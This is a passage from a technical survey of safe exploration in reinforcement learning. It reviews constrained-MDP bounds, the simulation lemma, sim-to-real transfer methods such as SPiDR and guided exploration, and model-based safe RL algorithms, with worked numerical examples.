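They do bound the total violation, but they add up the amounts above and below the limit before checking whether the sum is positive. This permits error cancellation, and the strict guarantee in fact depends on it. Early excesses can add up to about √(SAH³K) over K episodes, while aiming for the tighter limit saves Δ per episode. The total stops being positive once

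K · Δ ≥ √(S · A · H³ · K)

With Δ = εζ/H, this gives K = SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which is the strict bound. Meeting the strict standard online takes this many episodes because the early violations must be offset by enough cautious episodes later. Ignoring constants, the theorem allows the early excess in the example to reach 16 million units of cost. That excess doesn't matter if each unit is a simulated scrape, but if each is a real injury, a net violation of zero at the end doesn't undo the harm.

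The returned policy is also a mixture of every policy the agent has used. Before each episode, it picks one at random, possibly an unsafe early one. Its expected cost meets the limit only when averaged over this random choice.

### Knowing the dangerous part in advance

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) studies agents that learn on the real system and must never exceed the limit. Such agents need some prior knowledge, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem shows. AlwaysSafe gives them a small model of everything that affects safety. For a robot arm that can overheat, the model might track how often the motor has run in the past hour. It could leave out the location of the object the arm is reaching for, which affects the reward but not the temperature.

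The small model treats two situations as the same if every action has the same cost in both and leads to the same safety-relevant situations with the same probabilities. The agent can then calculate the exact expected cost of any policy that uses only this model. Such a policy is safe from the first episode, but it may get less reward because it ignores details that affect reward.

One test problem shows how much this matters. The agent reaches state 1 with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.1. In state 1, it can earn a reward of 1 only by taking an action with a cost of 1. In state 2, the zero-cost action earns the reward. The cost limit is 0.1.

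The small model can't distinguish the two states, so its policy takes the costly action 10% of the time in both and earns 0.18 on average. The best policy takes it one time in nine in state 1 and never in state 2, and earns 0.2. But an agent can calculate the best policy only if it knows that state 1 has probability 0.9. If it optimistically assumed 0.5, it would take the costly action 20% of the time in state 1, and its expected cost would be 0.18, almost double the limit.

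AlwaysSafe therefore calculates the highest cost a more detailed policy could have under any model consistent with the data. If this cost is too high, the best version of the algorithm tightens the limit and tries again. If no detailed policy passes, it uses the safe policy from the small model. Simão and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy it uses exceeds the limit.

In their tests, this version reached the best possible reward in the two-state problem without breaking the limit. A simpler version, which tested the detailed policy but never tightened the limit, used the safe policy throughout. In a grid with a cliff, an optimistic algorithm called OptCMDP broke the limit for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never broke it and lost less reward while learning.

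The cliff result is limited evidence because AlwaysSafe had only the rewards to learn. Every detail of the agent's position affected safety, so the "small" model was the full model of how the agent moved. The experiments also used narrower margins of error than the theory requires, so the safety theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Starting from a safe baseline

An agent can manage with less knowledge if it has a safe baseline policy, which is known to respect the limit but usually earns a modest reward. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent has such a policy and knows its exact expected cost.

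DOPE first repeats the baseline for a fixed number of episodes. It then picks a new policy for each episode using the most favourable model that fits the data, with an optimistic reward bonus for rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. It also adds a pessimistic margin to the cost of those actions, which keeps every policy's true expected cost within the limit with high probability.

At the fork, an agent of this kind could start by assuming that every crossing of the bridge ends in a fall. It could still cross on a random 5% of its trips, because the total risk would then be at most 0.05. If it learned from these crossings that the risk of a fall was closer to 0.5, it could raise the share towards 10%. This breaks the deadlock only under the looser reading of the limit, which applies to the risk before the robot picks its route. The robot still falls on half its crossings of a rotten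 bridge, and none of these falls count as violations under DOPE.

The cost of this caution is slow learning. Bura and colleagues prove that DOPE's total loss of reward over K episodes is at most of the order of

S · H³ · √(A · K) / g

where g is the gap between the limit and the baseline's cost. For OptCMDP, which may break the limit, the bound is S · H² · √(A · K). DOPE's bound is larger by H/g, so it guarantees the same average loss only after H²/g² times as many episodes. With 10 steps and a gap of 0.5, that is a factor of 400, the same as between the relaxed and strict standards.

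The baseline can't be safer than the safest policy, so g is never larger than ζ. A baseline close to the limit makes the factor larger and also lengthens the opening phase, which lasts for about S²AH⁴/g² episodes. One test streams media to a device whose buffer has 21 possible levels. At each of the 10 steps in an episode, the agent chooses fast or slow service, and it may use fast service for five steps on average. If the baseline uses it for one step on average, the formula gives about 550,000 opening episodes, ignoring constants.

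In the experiments, DOPE never broke the limit. It lost much less reward than OptPessLP, an earlier safe algorithm whose cost estimates were so pessimistic that it kept returning to the baseline. OptCMDP learned fastest in the streaming task but broke the limit by a wide margin. Contrary to what the formula suggests, less cautious baselines gave slightly better results, probably because they earned more while the agent was repeating them.

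DOPE may need less data than its bound suggests. For 100 states and 10 steps, the bound is about a thousand times the strict bound of Liu, Li and Yang, even if the baseline is as safe as possible. Liu, Li and Yang attribute the excess in such results to loose steps in the proofs. Bura and colleagues do not show that every agent that stays safe throughout needs the extra data.

### Does safe exploration come almost free?

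*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) gives the most optimistic answer. In reward-free exploration, the agent explores before anyone has specified a reward. Afterwards, it must be able to find a good policy for any reward it receives, without further trials.

The SWEET method also starts with a safe baseline. The agent estimates each policy's cost and adds a bound on the estimation error. It runs only the baseline until it can show that the baseline's cost is comfortably within the limit. Then, among all policies whose estimated cost plus error bound is within the limit, it runs the one it is most uncertain about. It stops when it is no longer very uncertain about any of these policies.

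The agent must also learn about policies that are too dangerous to run, because a later task may have a different limit. If it were still very uncertain about one of these policies, it would also be uncertain about a mixture with a small share of that policy and a large share of the baseline. That mixture would be safe, so the agent would have run it instead of stopping. Once the agent has no large uncertainty about the safe policies, it therefore can't have very large uncertainty about the unsafe ones.

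Without a cost limit, SWEET needs about HS²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best earlier result for reward-free exploration. With a limit during exploration only, it needs about

(H · S² · A / m²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes. Here m is the slack of the safest policy and κ is that of the baseline, on a scale where no episode can cost more than 1. The extra data is "nearly no additional" in the sense that the requirement grows no faster with the number of states, the number of actions, the length of the task or the accuracy.

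The slack can still change the bound a lot. A slack of 0.5 in a 10-step task is 0.05 on this scale, so 1/m² is 400. For small ε, safe exploration multiplies the bound by 400, and if the final policy must meet a new limit with equally little slack, the bound is multiplied by 400 again. If the slack were 0.5 on this scale, each factor would be only 4. The title is therefore fair for tasks with a lot of slack but misleading for the robot at the fork.

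Huang and colleagues also give a version for low-rank problems, in which a limited number of hidden features determine what happens next. Its bound doesn't depend on the number of states but depends even more strongly on the baseline's slack.

### Data or harmless failure?

If only the final policy matters and the agent can list all its states, a simulator's advantage is almost entirely that failures in it do no harm. In the example with 100 states, the strict algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues would try every action in every state 1.6 million times, however dangerous the action. An online agent needs data of the same order of magnitude, but its failures cause real damage. It also has to collect the data in real time. At one step per second, 640 million episodes of 10 steps would take about 200 years, while many copies of a simulator can run at high speed.

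If the agent may never exceed the limit, a simulator also reduces the data it needs, because simulated failures are harmless. An agent on the real system has to ration its risky trials. The robot with a simulator needed 40 crossings to judge the bridge. On a real rotten bridge, if it crossed at random on 5% to 10% of its trips, it would need 400 to 800 trips to make 40 crossings, and would fall on about 20 of them. A baseline policy makes this rationing possible, but the risky trials can still do harm.

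All these simulator counts apply only if the samples come from the true probabilities. If the simulated bridge is safer than the real one, more simulated crossings only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

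## How inaccurate can a simulator be before the risk returns?

Suppose the robot's simulator gives the bridge a fall rate of 2%, but the real rate is 8%, perhaps because the simulator leaves out the effect of damp on the wood. The robot falls about once in 40 simulated crossings, which is within the 5% limit, so it treats the bridge as safe. Its first real crossing then carries an 8% risk, which exceeds the limit.

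The sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator's behaviour and the real system's, does not have to be zero. The simulated risk is 0.03 below the limit, so the plan would still have been safe if the simulator had understated the risk by up to 0.03. For a single action, the tolerable error is the margin between the simulated risk and the limit. Most tasks take many actions, though, and small errors can add up.

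### How errors add up over many steps

The basic result on this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Let ε be the largest error, over all states and actions, in the simulator's probability for any set of next states. If an action causes a slip with probability 0.020 in the simulator and 0.021 in reality, the error for that action is 0.001.

Imagine running the same policy in the simulator and on the real system side by side, from the same starting state. Because the probabilities differ by at most ε, we can match up the random outcomes so that both runs move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. After t steps, the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^t, which is at least 1 − tε. While they are identical, either both have failed or neither has. The probability of failing within H steps can therefore differ by at most

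1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, Hε is 0.1 (the exact expression gives 0.095), so a policy that never fails in simulation could fail in almost one real run in ten.

The error in the total cost grows faster, because a run that goes wrong early can keep incurring costs. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected costs at step t differ by at most tε. Adding this up over steps 0 to H − 1 gives

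ε · (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2

or about εH²/2, which is 5 for the same numbers. A task that is twice as long can have twice the error in its failure probability and four times the error in its total cost.

For long tasks this bound becomes useless, because it keeps adding errors even after the two runs have almost certainly separated. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) fixes this by tracking how much the two state distributions still overlap. In the 100-step example, its formula lowers the bound only from 4.95 to 4.79. The improvement is larger with a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.02, where no policy can have a total above 100. The usual bound is then 198, and the new one is 66.

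They also show that nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. Their example compares two worlds. In one, the agent stays in a good state forever, while in the other it has a probability ε at each step of entering a bad state that it can never leave.

The lemma requires a very accurate simulator. If a robot may fail in at most 5% of its 100-step runs, ε can be at most about 0.0005, even when the policy never fails in simulation. If the policy fails in 2% of simulated runs, the limit on ε drops to about 0.0003.

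The lemma describes the worst case, in which every error makes failure more likely and is never corrected. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) is less strict because it averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. For example, badly modelled snow in a driving simulator doesn't affect a policy that never drives in snow.

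Measuring errors only by probability can also be too harsh. If a simulated car always stops at 20.00 metres and the real one always stops at 20.01, the two never reach the same state, so ε is 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version for systems without randomness that uses the distance between states instead. If the simulator's error in a single step is at most e, and an existing gap between the two runs can grow by a factor of at most L per step, then after t steps the gap is at most

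e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1))

With an error of 1 mm per step, the gap after 50 steps is at most 10 mm if L is 0.9, 50 mm if L is 1, and 1.16 metres if L is 1.1. A simulator that is accurate enough for a slow cart may therefore be far too inaccurate for a robot that balances on one leg.

L includes the policy's reactions, and the formula assumes that these always widen the gap, but a good controller's reactions narrow it. The tokamak controller adjusted its coils so often that it had many chances to correct a small deviation before it grew. For a system like that, the bound can be much too pessimistic.

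### Why a planner tends to find the errors

A simulator can be right on average and still lead a planner to take too much risk. Suppose a town has 20 bridges, each with a real risk of 0.08, and the simulator gives ten of them a risk of 0.02 and the other ten 0.14. A planner with a limit of 0.05 will use only the ten bridges whose risk is underestimated, and the real risk of each one exceeds the limit. Similarly, auction winners often overpay because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the value most.

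A more thorough search is more likely to exploit the simulator's errors. If one plan in 10,000 exploits a fault in the physics engine, a planner that tries ten plans will probably miss the fault, but one that tries a million will find about 100 such plans. It will choose one of them if the fault makes that plan look better than every plan that doesn't exploit it.

Optimisation also leaves no margin for simulator error when taking more risk increases reward, because the best policy then takes as much risk as the limit allows. The lottery at the rotten bridge, for example, has a risk of exactly 5%, which is the limit. If the bridge gives way on 51% of crossings instead of the simulated 50%, the risk is 5.1% and the policy exceeds the limit.

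*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a plan that meets the cost limit in simulation breaks it in reality, however small the simulator's error. An agent chooses once between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that earns a reward and incurs a cost at every later step. With an error of 0.05, the bolder action leads there with probability 0.55 in simulation and 0.60 in reality, and the more cautious action with probability 0.50 in simulation and 0.55 in reality. The cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.55. The planner picks the bolder action, which exactly meets the limit in simulation but breaks it in reality, although the cautious action would have been safe. The same construction works for any smaller error, with a different limit.

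The loss of reward is easier to bound. Lobel and Parr show that, without a cost limit, the plan that is best in an inaccurate model falls short of the truly best plan by at most twice the error bound for a single policy. The bound doubles because the model may underestimate the reward of the truly best plan and overestimate the reward of the chosen one. In the 100-step example, the loss is at most 9.6 out of a possible 100.

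### Training in many simulated worlds

Engineers rarely know a robot's exact mass, the friction of its floor or the strength of its motors. Domain randomisation deals with this by training the policy in many simulated worlds, each with different values for these properties. Degrave and colleagues varied the properties of the plasma in this way. When there is a cost limit d, the usual method is to find the policy that maximises average reward across the worlds while keeping average cost at or below d.

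Averaging risk across simulated worlds can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose three simulated bridges have fall rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Their average is 0.047, which is within the limit, so the robot may cross. If the real bridge has a fall rate of 0.08, crossing it exceeds the limit, even though one of the simulated bridges matched it exactly.

One remedy is to require the policy to meet the limit in every world. According to As and colleagues, such methods come with proofs but are hard to scale, and they usually require engineers to make major changes to their training process. The resulting policies can also be very cautious, because a single simulated bridge with a fall rate of 0.5 would rule out crossing.

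All the simulated worlds may also share the same fault. In the example with two actions, every world understates the risk, so no weighting of the average would help. Widening the range of worlds may not help either. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle setting that varied between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. When they tested the policies in a more realistic simulator, the car broke the cost limit every time. The training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, and presumably no throttle setting could make up for that.

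### Charging the agent for disagreement

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps domain randomisation but makes the agent pay for going where the simulated worlds disagree. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γK / (1 − γ)) · average mismatch

The mismatch is the average distance the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones. K is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. The formula averages the mismatch over the worlds and over whatever the policy visits in them.

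Suppose γ is 0.99, K is 10 per metre and the average mismatch is 5 mm. The second term is then 99 × 10 × 0.005 = 4.95. With a cost limit of 25, the policy is certain to comply on the real system only if its simulated cost is at most 20.05.

Engineers can't calculate the mismatch without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At each step of training, it simulates the same action from the same state in several worlds. It then measures the variance of each coordinate of the resulting states and adds the variances up. If v is this sum, the agent's cost for the step becomes

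c + λ · v

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a car's position after one second on a straight road is 1.99, 2.00 or 2.01 metres, depending on the world. The variance is 0.0001, so the penalty is tiny. If the positions after a sharp turn are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 metres, the variance is 0.25, and the policy learns to take the turn more gently or avoid it. Degrave and colleagues had built a similar penalty into their tokamak simulator by hand.

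Any method for constrained problems can then train the policy using the higher cost and the original limit. A simpler idea is to lower the limit in simulation and leave the cost unchanged. As and colleagues tried this on a real race car, with simulated limits of 7.5 and 0. The lower limits reduced the car's cost but did not bring it within the real limit. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that complied even in simulation. Lowering the limit also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

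### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem is that if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term for every state and action, the penalised cost in simulation is at least as large as the real cost. A policy that keeps the penalised cost within the limit therefore keeps the real cost within it too. Such a policy may not exist, in which case As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning cautiously on the real system.

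It is harder to show that disagreement between the worlds indicates how wrong they are. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mismatch is at most a multiple of v plus some correction terms. Some of these terms shrink as the number of worlds grows, but one doesn't, because it measures how far the real system is from the whole collection of simulated ones. The proof therefore assumes that this distance is small. It also assumes that the predicted outcomes always vary by at least some minimum amount.

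These assumptions are necessary because simulators can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose every simulated bridge has a fall rate of 0.02. If SPiDR simulates one crossing in each of eight worlds, there is an 85% chance that all eight robots get across. The outcomes are then identical and the penalty is zero, even if the real bridge has a fall rate of 0.08. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case, but engineers can't tell from the simulator alone whether those assumptions hold.

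The bound also requires the expected future cost to change gradually from state to state. At the edge of a ravine, a robot can be safe in one position and destroyed if it moves a centimetre, so K would have to be very large.

### Tests on a real car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on two machines. The first was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal. It incurred a cost for leaving its arena and for hitting obstacles, and harder impacts cost more. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at any step on which a joint came too close to the end of its range, because its legs can then collide and make it fall. They tested each car policy five times and each Go1 policy ten times.

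Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR's policies met it on both. They also earned more reward on the car, because the other policies drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, SPiDR followed the commands in every trial without falling. RAMU, a rival method designed for robustness, did so in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison is not quite fair, because RAMU trained in a single simulated world, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed.

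SPiDR was also tested on six tasks that used simulators for both training and testing, but with different physics. In one Safety Gym task, for example, the damping of the robot's joints was fixed in training and up to 40% lower in the test. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single world exceeded it in all six. In the race-car task, which had the most realistic differences in physics, SPiDR was the only method to meet the limit, and it earned much more reward than RAMU.

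Eight simulated worlds per step were enough to stay within the safety limit in the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number. The extra computation increased the training time for a policy that used camera images from 30 minutes to about 33.

The results are encouraging for moderate harms but are weaker evidence about rare disasters. The Go1 tests had 50 trials, ten for each of five policies, and a robot that falls in 5% of trials still has an 8% chance of completing 50 without a fall.

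SPiDR trains its policy without real data, but choosing λ uses real data. The SPiDR paper recommends starting with a penalty about as large as the cost, testing the resulting policy on the real system, and then lowering λ until the real cost is close to the limit. If the first λ is high enough, the first real run is safe, and later runs are needed only to recover reward. However, someone has to judge beforehand what is high enough, and each reduction brings the real system closer to violating the limit.

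### Using the simulator to learn how to explore

When a simulator is too inaccurate for a policy trained in it to work in reality, it may still help an agent collect better real data. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, observe that exploring often takes less precision than completing the task. A robot arm has to push a puck in exactly the right way to get it to a target, but almost any contact with the puck shows how it slides.

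One example is a kind of combination lock. At each step, the agent can either take a small immediate reward and lose its chance at a larger one, or continue towards the end. Continuing to the end succeeds with probability 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality. The best policy in the simulator is therefore to take the small reward at once, while the best policy in reality is to continue.

If the agent starts its real learning with the simulator's best policy, it never reaches the last step, where the simulator is wrong. Random actions rarely get it there either because, as in Deep Sea, it has to make the right choice at every step. But the simulator is accurate up to the last step, so an agent can use it to learn how to get there, and then learn the true odds at that step from a few real attempts.

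In the general theory, direct transfer gives a policy within 2H²ε of the best possible reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some problems, an agent that adds random actions to the simulator's best policy can't do much better than the size of the gap without a number of real episodes that grows exponentially with H. Their method instead trains a set of policies that together reach every kind of situation in the simulator. On the real system, the agent follows one of these policies up to some step and then acts at random. If the simulator's error is at most

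λ* / (64 · d · H · A³)

the method can find a policy within any chosen distance η of the best. The number of real episodes it needs is of the order of d²H¹⁶/η⁸, up to a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of features that describe the system, A is the number of actions, and λ* measures how easily the simulated agent can reach every kind of situation.

This is an advance in theory because the required accuracy of the simulator no longer depends on how good the final policy has to be, but it has little direct use in practice. For a ten-step version of the lock, with d = 4, A = 2 and λ* = 1/4, the simulator's error can be at most 1/81,920. With a simulator that accurate, direct transfer already comes within 0.0025 of the best reward. To get within 0.001, the formula requires about 10⁴¹ real episodes.

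The experiments are more persuasive. In the main one, a real robot arm had to push a 75 mm wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies in a simulator for 20 million steps, rewarding them both for doing the task and for behaving differently from one another. These policies then collected data on the real robot, and a separate policy learned from that data for about 90 minutes. This worked in all six runs. A policy trained to do the task in simulation failed in all six of its runs, even though it also continued to learn on the real robot. If the two methods were equally good, six successes in twelve runs would all go to the exploration method by chance only once in 924 times.

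Two tests of transfer from one simulator to another gave similar results. In one, a robot arm earned a reward only if it touched a small hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick. The directly transferred policy never touched the ball, so the agent learned nothing from its data, but the exploration policies touched it often enough for the agent to learn the task. In the other, an arm had to hammer in a nail. Direct transfer worked, but the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often than with the exploration policies.

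None of this real exploration had a cost limit. The only precaution in the puck task's reward was a penalty if the puck left the table, which is reasonable for a puck. The result shows that simulation can make real exploration more efficient, not that it can make it safer. The method may even conflict with safety, since Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the random actions are essential to their guarantee. Without them, the exploration policies might never try the one action that distinguishes two possible real worlds, but that action might be dangerous, such as a step forward at the edge of a ravine.

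### A guide that has already made the mistakes

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, use the simulator to teach an agent to explore safely. They first train a policy called the guide in a controlled environment where safety violations do no harm. The guide receives no task reward and learns to explore as widely as possible while keeping its safety cost within the limit.

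A second policy, the student, then learns the actual task in a setting where violations count. The student acts at the start of each episode. As soon as it incurs any cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for choosing actions the guide would choose, and this bonus is larger when the student is less safe.

Yang and colleagues tested this on three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with ten runs of each and limits of 5, 8 and 25 on the total cost of an episode. Their method stayed within the limit throughout the student's training. So did EGPO, a method whose expert could already do the task, but its final policy was unsafe without the expert. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early on, as did agents that adapted a pretrained policy. Starting from a safe policy was apparently not enough, because the agents' behavior became less safe as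 they adapted to the new reward.

When the guide collected all the data, the student failed to learn a safe policy that performed well. A version that handed control from the guide to the student on a fixed schedule exceeded the limit in the two harder tasks.

The switch suits harms that build up over an episode, such as time spent in a danger zone. It would not save the robot at the fork, because the first harm the student causes there is a fall into the ravine.

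These tests also had no sim-to-real gap. Both settings were simulated with the same physics and differed mainly in whether there was a goal. The theorem also assumes that every policy has exactly the same expected cost in both settings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the costs or the system's behaviour change, the guide may not provide useful information about safety. A guide that had learned on a bridge with a fall rate of 0.02 would lead the student onto one with a rate of 0.08.

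### Is some real exploration always necessary?

A simulator can be imperfect and still replace real-world exploration, provided its error fits within the plan's safety margin. The tests of SPiDR show that a policy can meet its safety limit on a real machine after exploring only in simulation. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably still be necessary because no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly, but that reason is not sufficient by itself.

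But engineers need real-world data to know that the error is small enough. If an action never causes an accident in the simulator, they would still need about 10,000 real trials without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its real accident rate is below 0.0003. The simulation lemma requires this kind of accuracy for every action in every state, which would take so much real data that they would hardly need the simulator.

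Engineers rely on physics to predict what they have not tested. They can weigh a car, measure the grip of its tyres or load a bridge with sandbags without putting a robot at risk. When a few measurable quantities determine what a machine does, it may need no risky exploration. The need for such exploration is much harder to rule out in streets, hospitals and homes, where the builders of a simulator may not know what they have left out. Domain randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because it varies only what they thought to include, such as the friction of a floor.

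For such places, it would be sensible to explore the real system with guidance from a simulator and a limit on harm. Wagenmaker and colleagues studied a gap between the simulator and the real system, but set no limit on harm. Yang and colleagues did set one, though their work involved no such gap. As and colleagues call for methods that combine simulated training with safe exploration on the real system. They point to 2022 work by Kaushik and colleagues, who trained a collection of policies in simulation and then chose among them with real data, using the kind of safe optimisation that SafeOpt introduced. A cautious policy trained in a simulator with a large penalty could serve as the safe starting option that SafeOpt needs.

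## Can a model learned from real data replace the simulator?

An agent could build its own simulator from data from the real system, instead of relying on one built by engineers. It runs a policy, records the results and fits a model to them. Then it practises in the model and runs a new policy in reality only if the model predicts that the policy is safe. Each real run adds data and improves the model.

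A model learned from real data, often called a world model, is least reliable in states the agent has never visited. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) explain in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that safe exploration is circular. The agent can't model danger accurately without encountering states that may be unsafe, but it has to know where the danger is before it can avoid every unsafe state.

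The delivery robot can't avoid this circularity because its model has no data about the bridge. Any fall rate the model predicts for a crossing is an extrapolation that isn't based on the condition of the wood.

A learned model helps with exploration when safe actions reveal something about risky ones, which is often true of machines. Suppose a car has 1 metre in which to stop, and we know only that its brakes slow it by between 1.67 and 2.5 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second it needs between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, so it might crash. From 1.8 metres per second it needs at most 0.97 metres, so testing the brakes at that speed is safe. If the test narrows the braking range to between 2.05 and 2.2, the car needs at most 0.98 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so that speed is safe too. This reasoning fails if there is oil on the part of the floor where the car brakes next.

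### Looking a few steps ahead

An influential early method, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021), uses the observation that an agent can often avoid accidents by predicting only a short time ahead. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is already in an "irrecoverable" state, even though it has not hit anyone yet. To avoid such states, the agent only needs to predict as far ahead as the time it takes to brake.

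Their agent receives a penalty of C at every step after a violation, forever. If an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within H steps, every unsafe action looks worse than every safe one as long as

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C has to be above 0.11 if disaster follows within 10 steps, and above 151 if it can take 500. The agent needs a larger penalty when disaster is further away because it discounts the future and collects rewards in the meantime.

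The proof covers systems without randomness and assumes a calibrated model, which Thomas and colleagues define as one that predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent can then judge each action by its worst possible outcome. In the program they tested, the agent instead averaged over several neural networks, because assuming the worst seemed to limit exploration. It also gathered its first data by acting at random, so it had no protection at the start.

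The program was tested on four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling, and one had to run without hitting its head on the ground. The program earned rewards similar to or higher than those of safe methods that learn without a model, and it committed a fraction of the safety violations, but it didn't eliminate them. Looking further ahead would not necessarily help, because the model's errors compound.

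### Safe in every plausible model

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, turn the reasoning about the car's brakes into a general algorithm. Their agent fits a Gaussian process to data about what its actions do. Any model that stays within the resulting margins of error is plausible. In the practical version of the rule, the agent may run a policy π only if

max J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where the maximum is over all plausible models f, and J_c(π, f) is the policy's expected cost if f is correct.

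The agent first ignores reward. Among the policies it may run, it picks the one that passes through the states and actions it is least sure about. The new data narrow the margins, which lowers the worst-case cost of other policies and expands the safe set, as in SafeOpt. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward. As and colleagues point out that earlier SafeOpt-type methods search directly over a policy's parameters, so they can handle only simple controllers with few parameters.

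They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the cost limit and the agent ends up with a policy close to the best one it can safely reach. Their bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more. The agent must start with at least one safe policy and know an upper bound on the norm of the true dynamics. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no realistic way to derive this kind of upper bound.

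The experiments with Gaussian processes used two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraint. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe, as was an algorithm that explored without a limit. However, both earned more reward afterwards than ActSafe, whose caution limited its reward.

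### When to hand over to a cautious policy

ActSafe's reward can be arbitrarily poor while it explores. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious baseline policy and explores while it works on the task. Before each real action, the agent adds up two amounts:

(cost so far) + γ^t · (pessimistic future cost)

The future cost is what the agent would incur if it took the proposed action at step t and then followed the cautious policy. It is pessimistic because the agent adds a penalty wherever its model is uncertain. If the sum is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy.

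Suppose a race car has a cost limit of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99. By step 20 it has incurred a discounted cost of 4, and its learned policy proposes to cut close past a stack of tyres. The model predicts a future cost of 5, and uncertainty adds 3. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82, the sum is

4 + 0.82 × (5 + 3) = 10.5

and the cautious policy takes over. Some episodes later, the car knows more about how it handles near the tyres, and the penalty for uncertainty has dropped from 3 to 1. The sum is then 4 + 0.82 × 6 = 8.9, so the car may cut the corner.

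The rule switches to the cautious policy while enough of the limit remains, on average, for that policy to finish the episode.

At the fork, the pessimistic cost of crossing the bridge is 0.5, far above the limit, so the rule always sends the robot down the road and the deadlock remains.

A practice run inside the model ends when it reaches a point where the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. If the cautious policy would earn 6 and another route earns 9 without triggering the handover, the agent learns to take that route. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high in two tasks because the agent no longer learned from its handovers.

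Like DOPE, SOOPER adds uncertainty to an action's predicted cost but also rewards the agent for that uncertainty, so the agent looks for unfamiliar situations it can explore within the cost limit. Wendl and colleagues prove that every policy the agent runs meets the limit with high probability. They also bound the total reward the agent loses while learning, and for systems simple enough to learn, this loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

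The proof requires that the cautious policy's expected cost be no higher than the best policy's from every state. This is a strong requirement because the agent may use the cautious policy in situations that policy would never have entered by itself, such as next to a wall at high speed, and it has to be safe there too.

The theoretical penalty for uncertainty can also be very large. For a machine with seven state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and a margin of three standard deviations, the formula gives a weight of about 10,800. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 11 to the cost of a single step, which is more than the race car's entire limit. In the practical version, engineers choose this weight.

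### Testing a policy in a sample of models

Nobody can check infinitely many plausible models. Vignola and colleagues point out that earlier methods deal with this by using heuristics or, like SOOPER, by adding penalties. Their method, SBSRL, draws a finite number of random models from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in every one. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the method keeps a margin of 1, so the policy's cost can be at most 9 in each model. A policy with costs of 6, 8 and 11 in three sampled models is rejected because of the third, even though its average cost is 8.3. After each real episode, the agent adjusts any sampled model that falls outside the new margins of error.

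The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the truth everywhere. To make this happen with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples M must be at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−D · (B²/2 + φ)))

Here D is the number of state variables and B limits how far the truth can be from the initial model. A closer match requires a larger φ. With B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 samples, and one with seven needs about 5 × 10¹⁵.

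Vignola and colleagues call this a worst case and used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments. On the pendulum and the cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in all five runs, while a version that checked only the average model did not. But the main experiments also used a faster sampling method that the theorem does not cover. In a separate comparison, the sampling method closest to the theorem also had no violations, but it too used only 30 samples.

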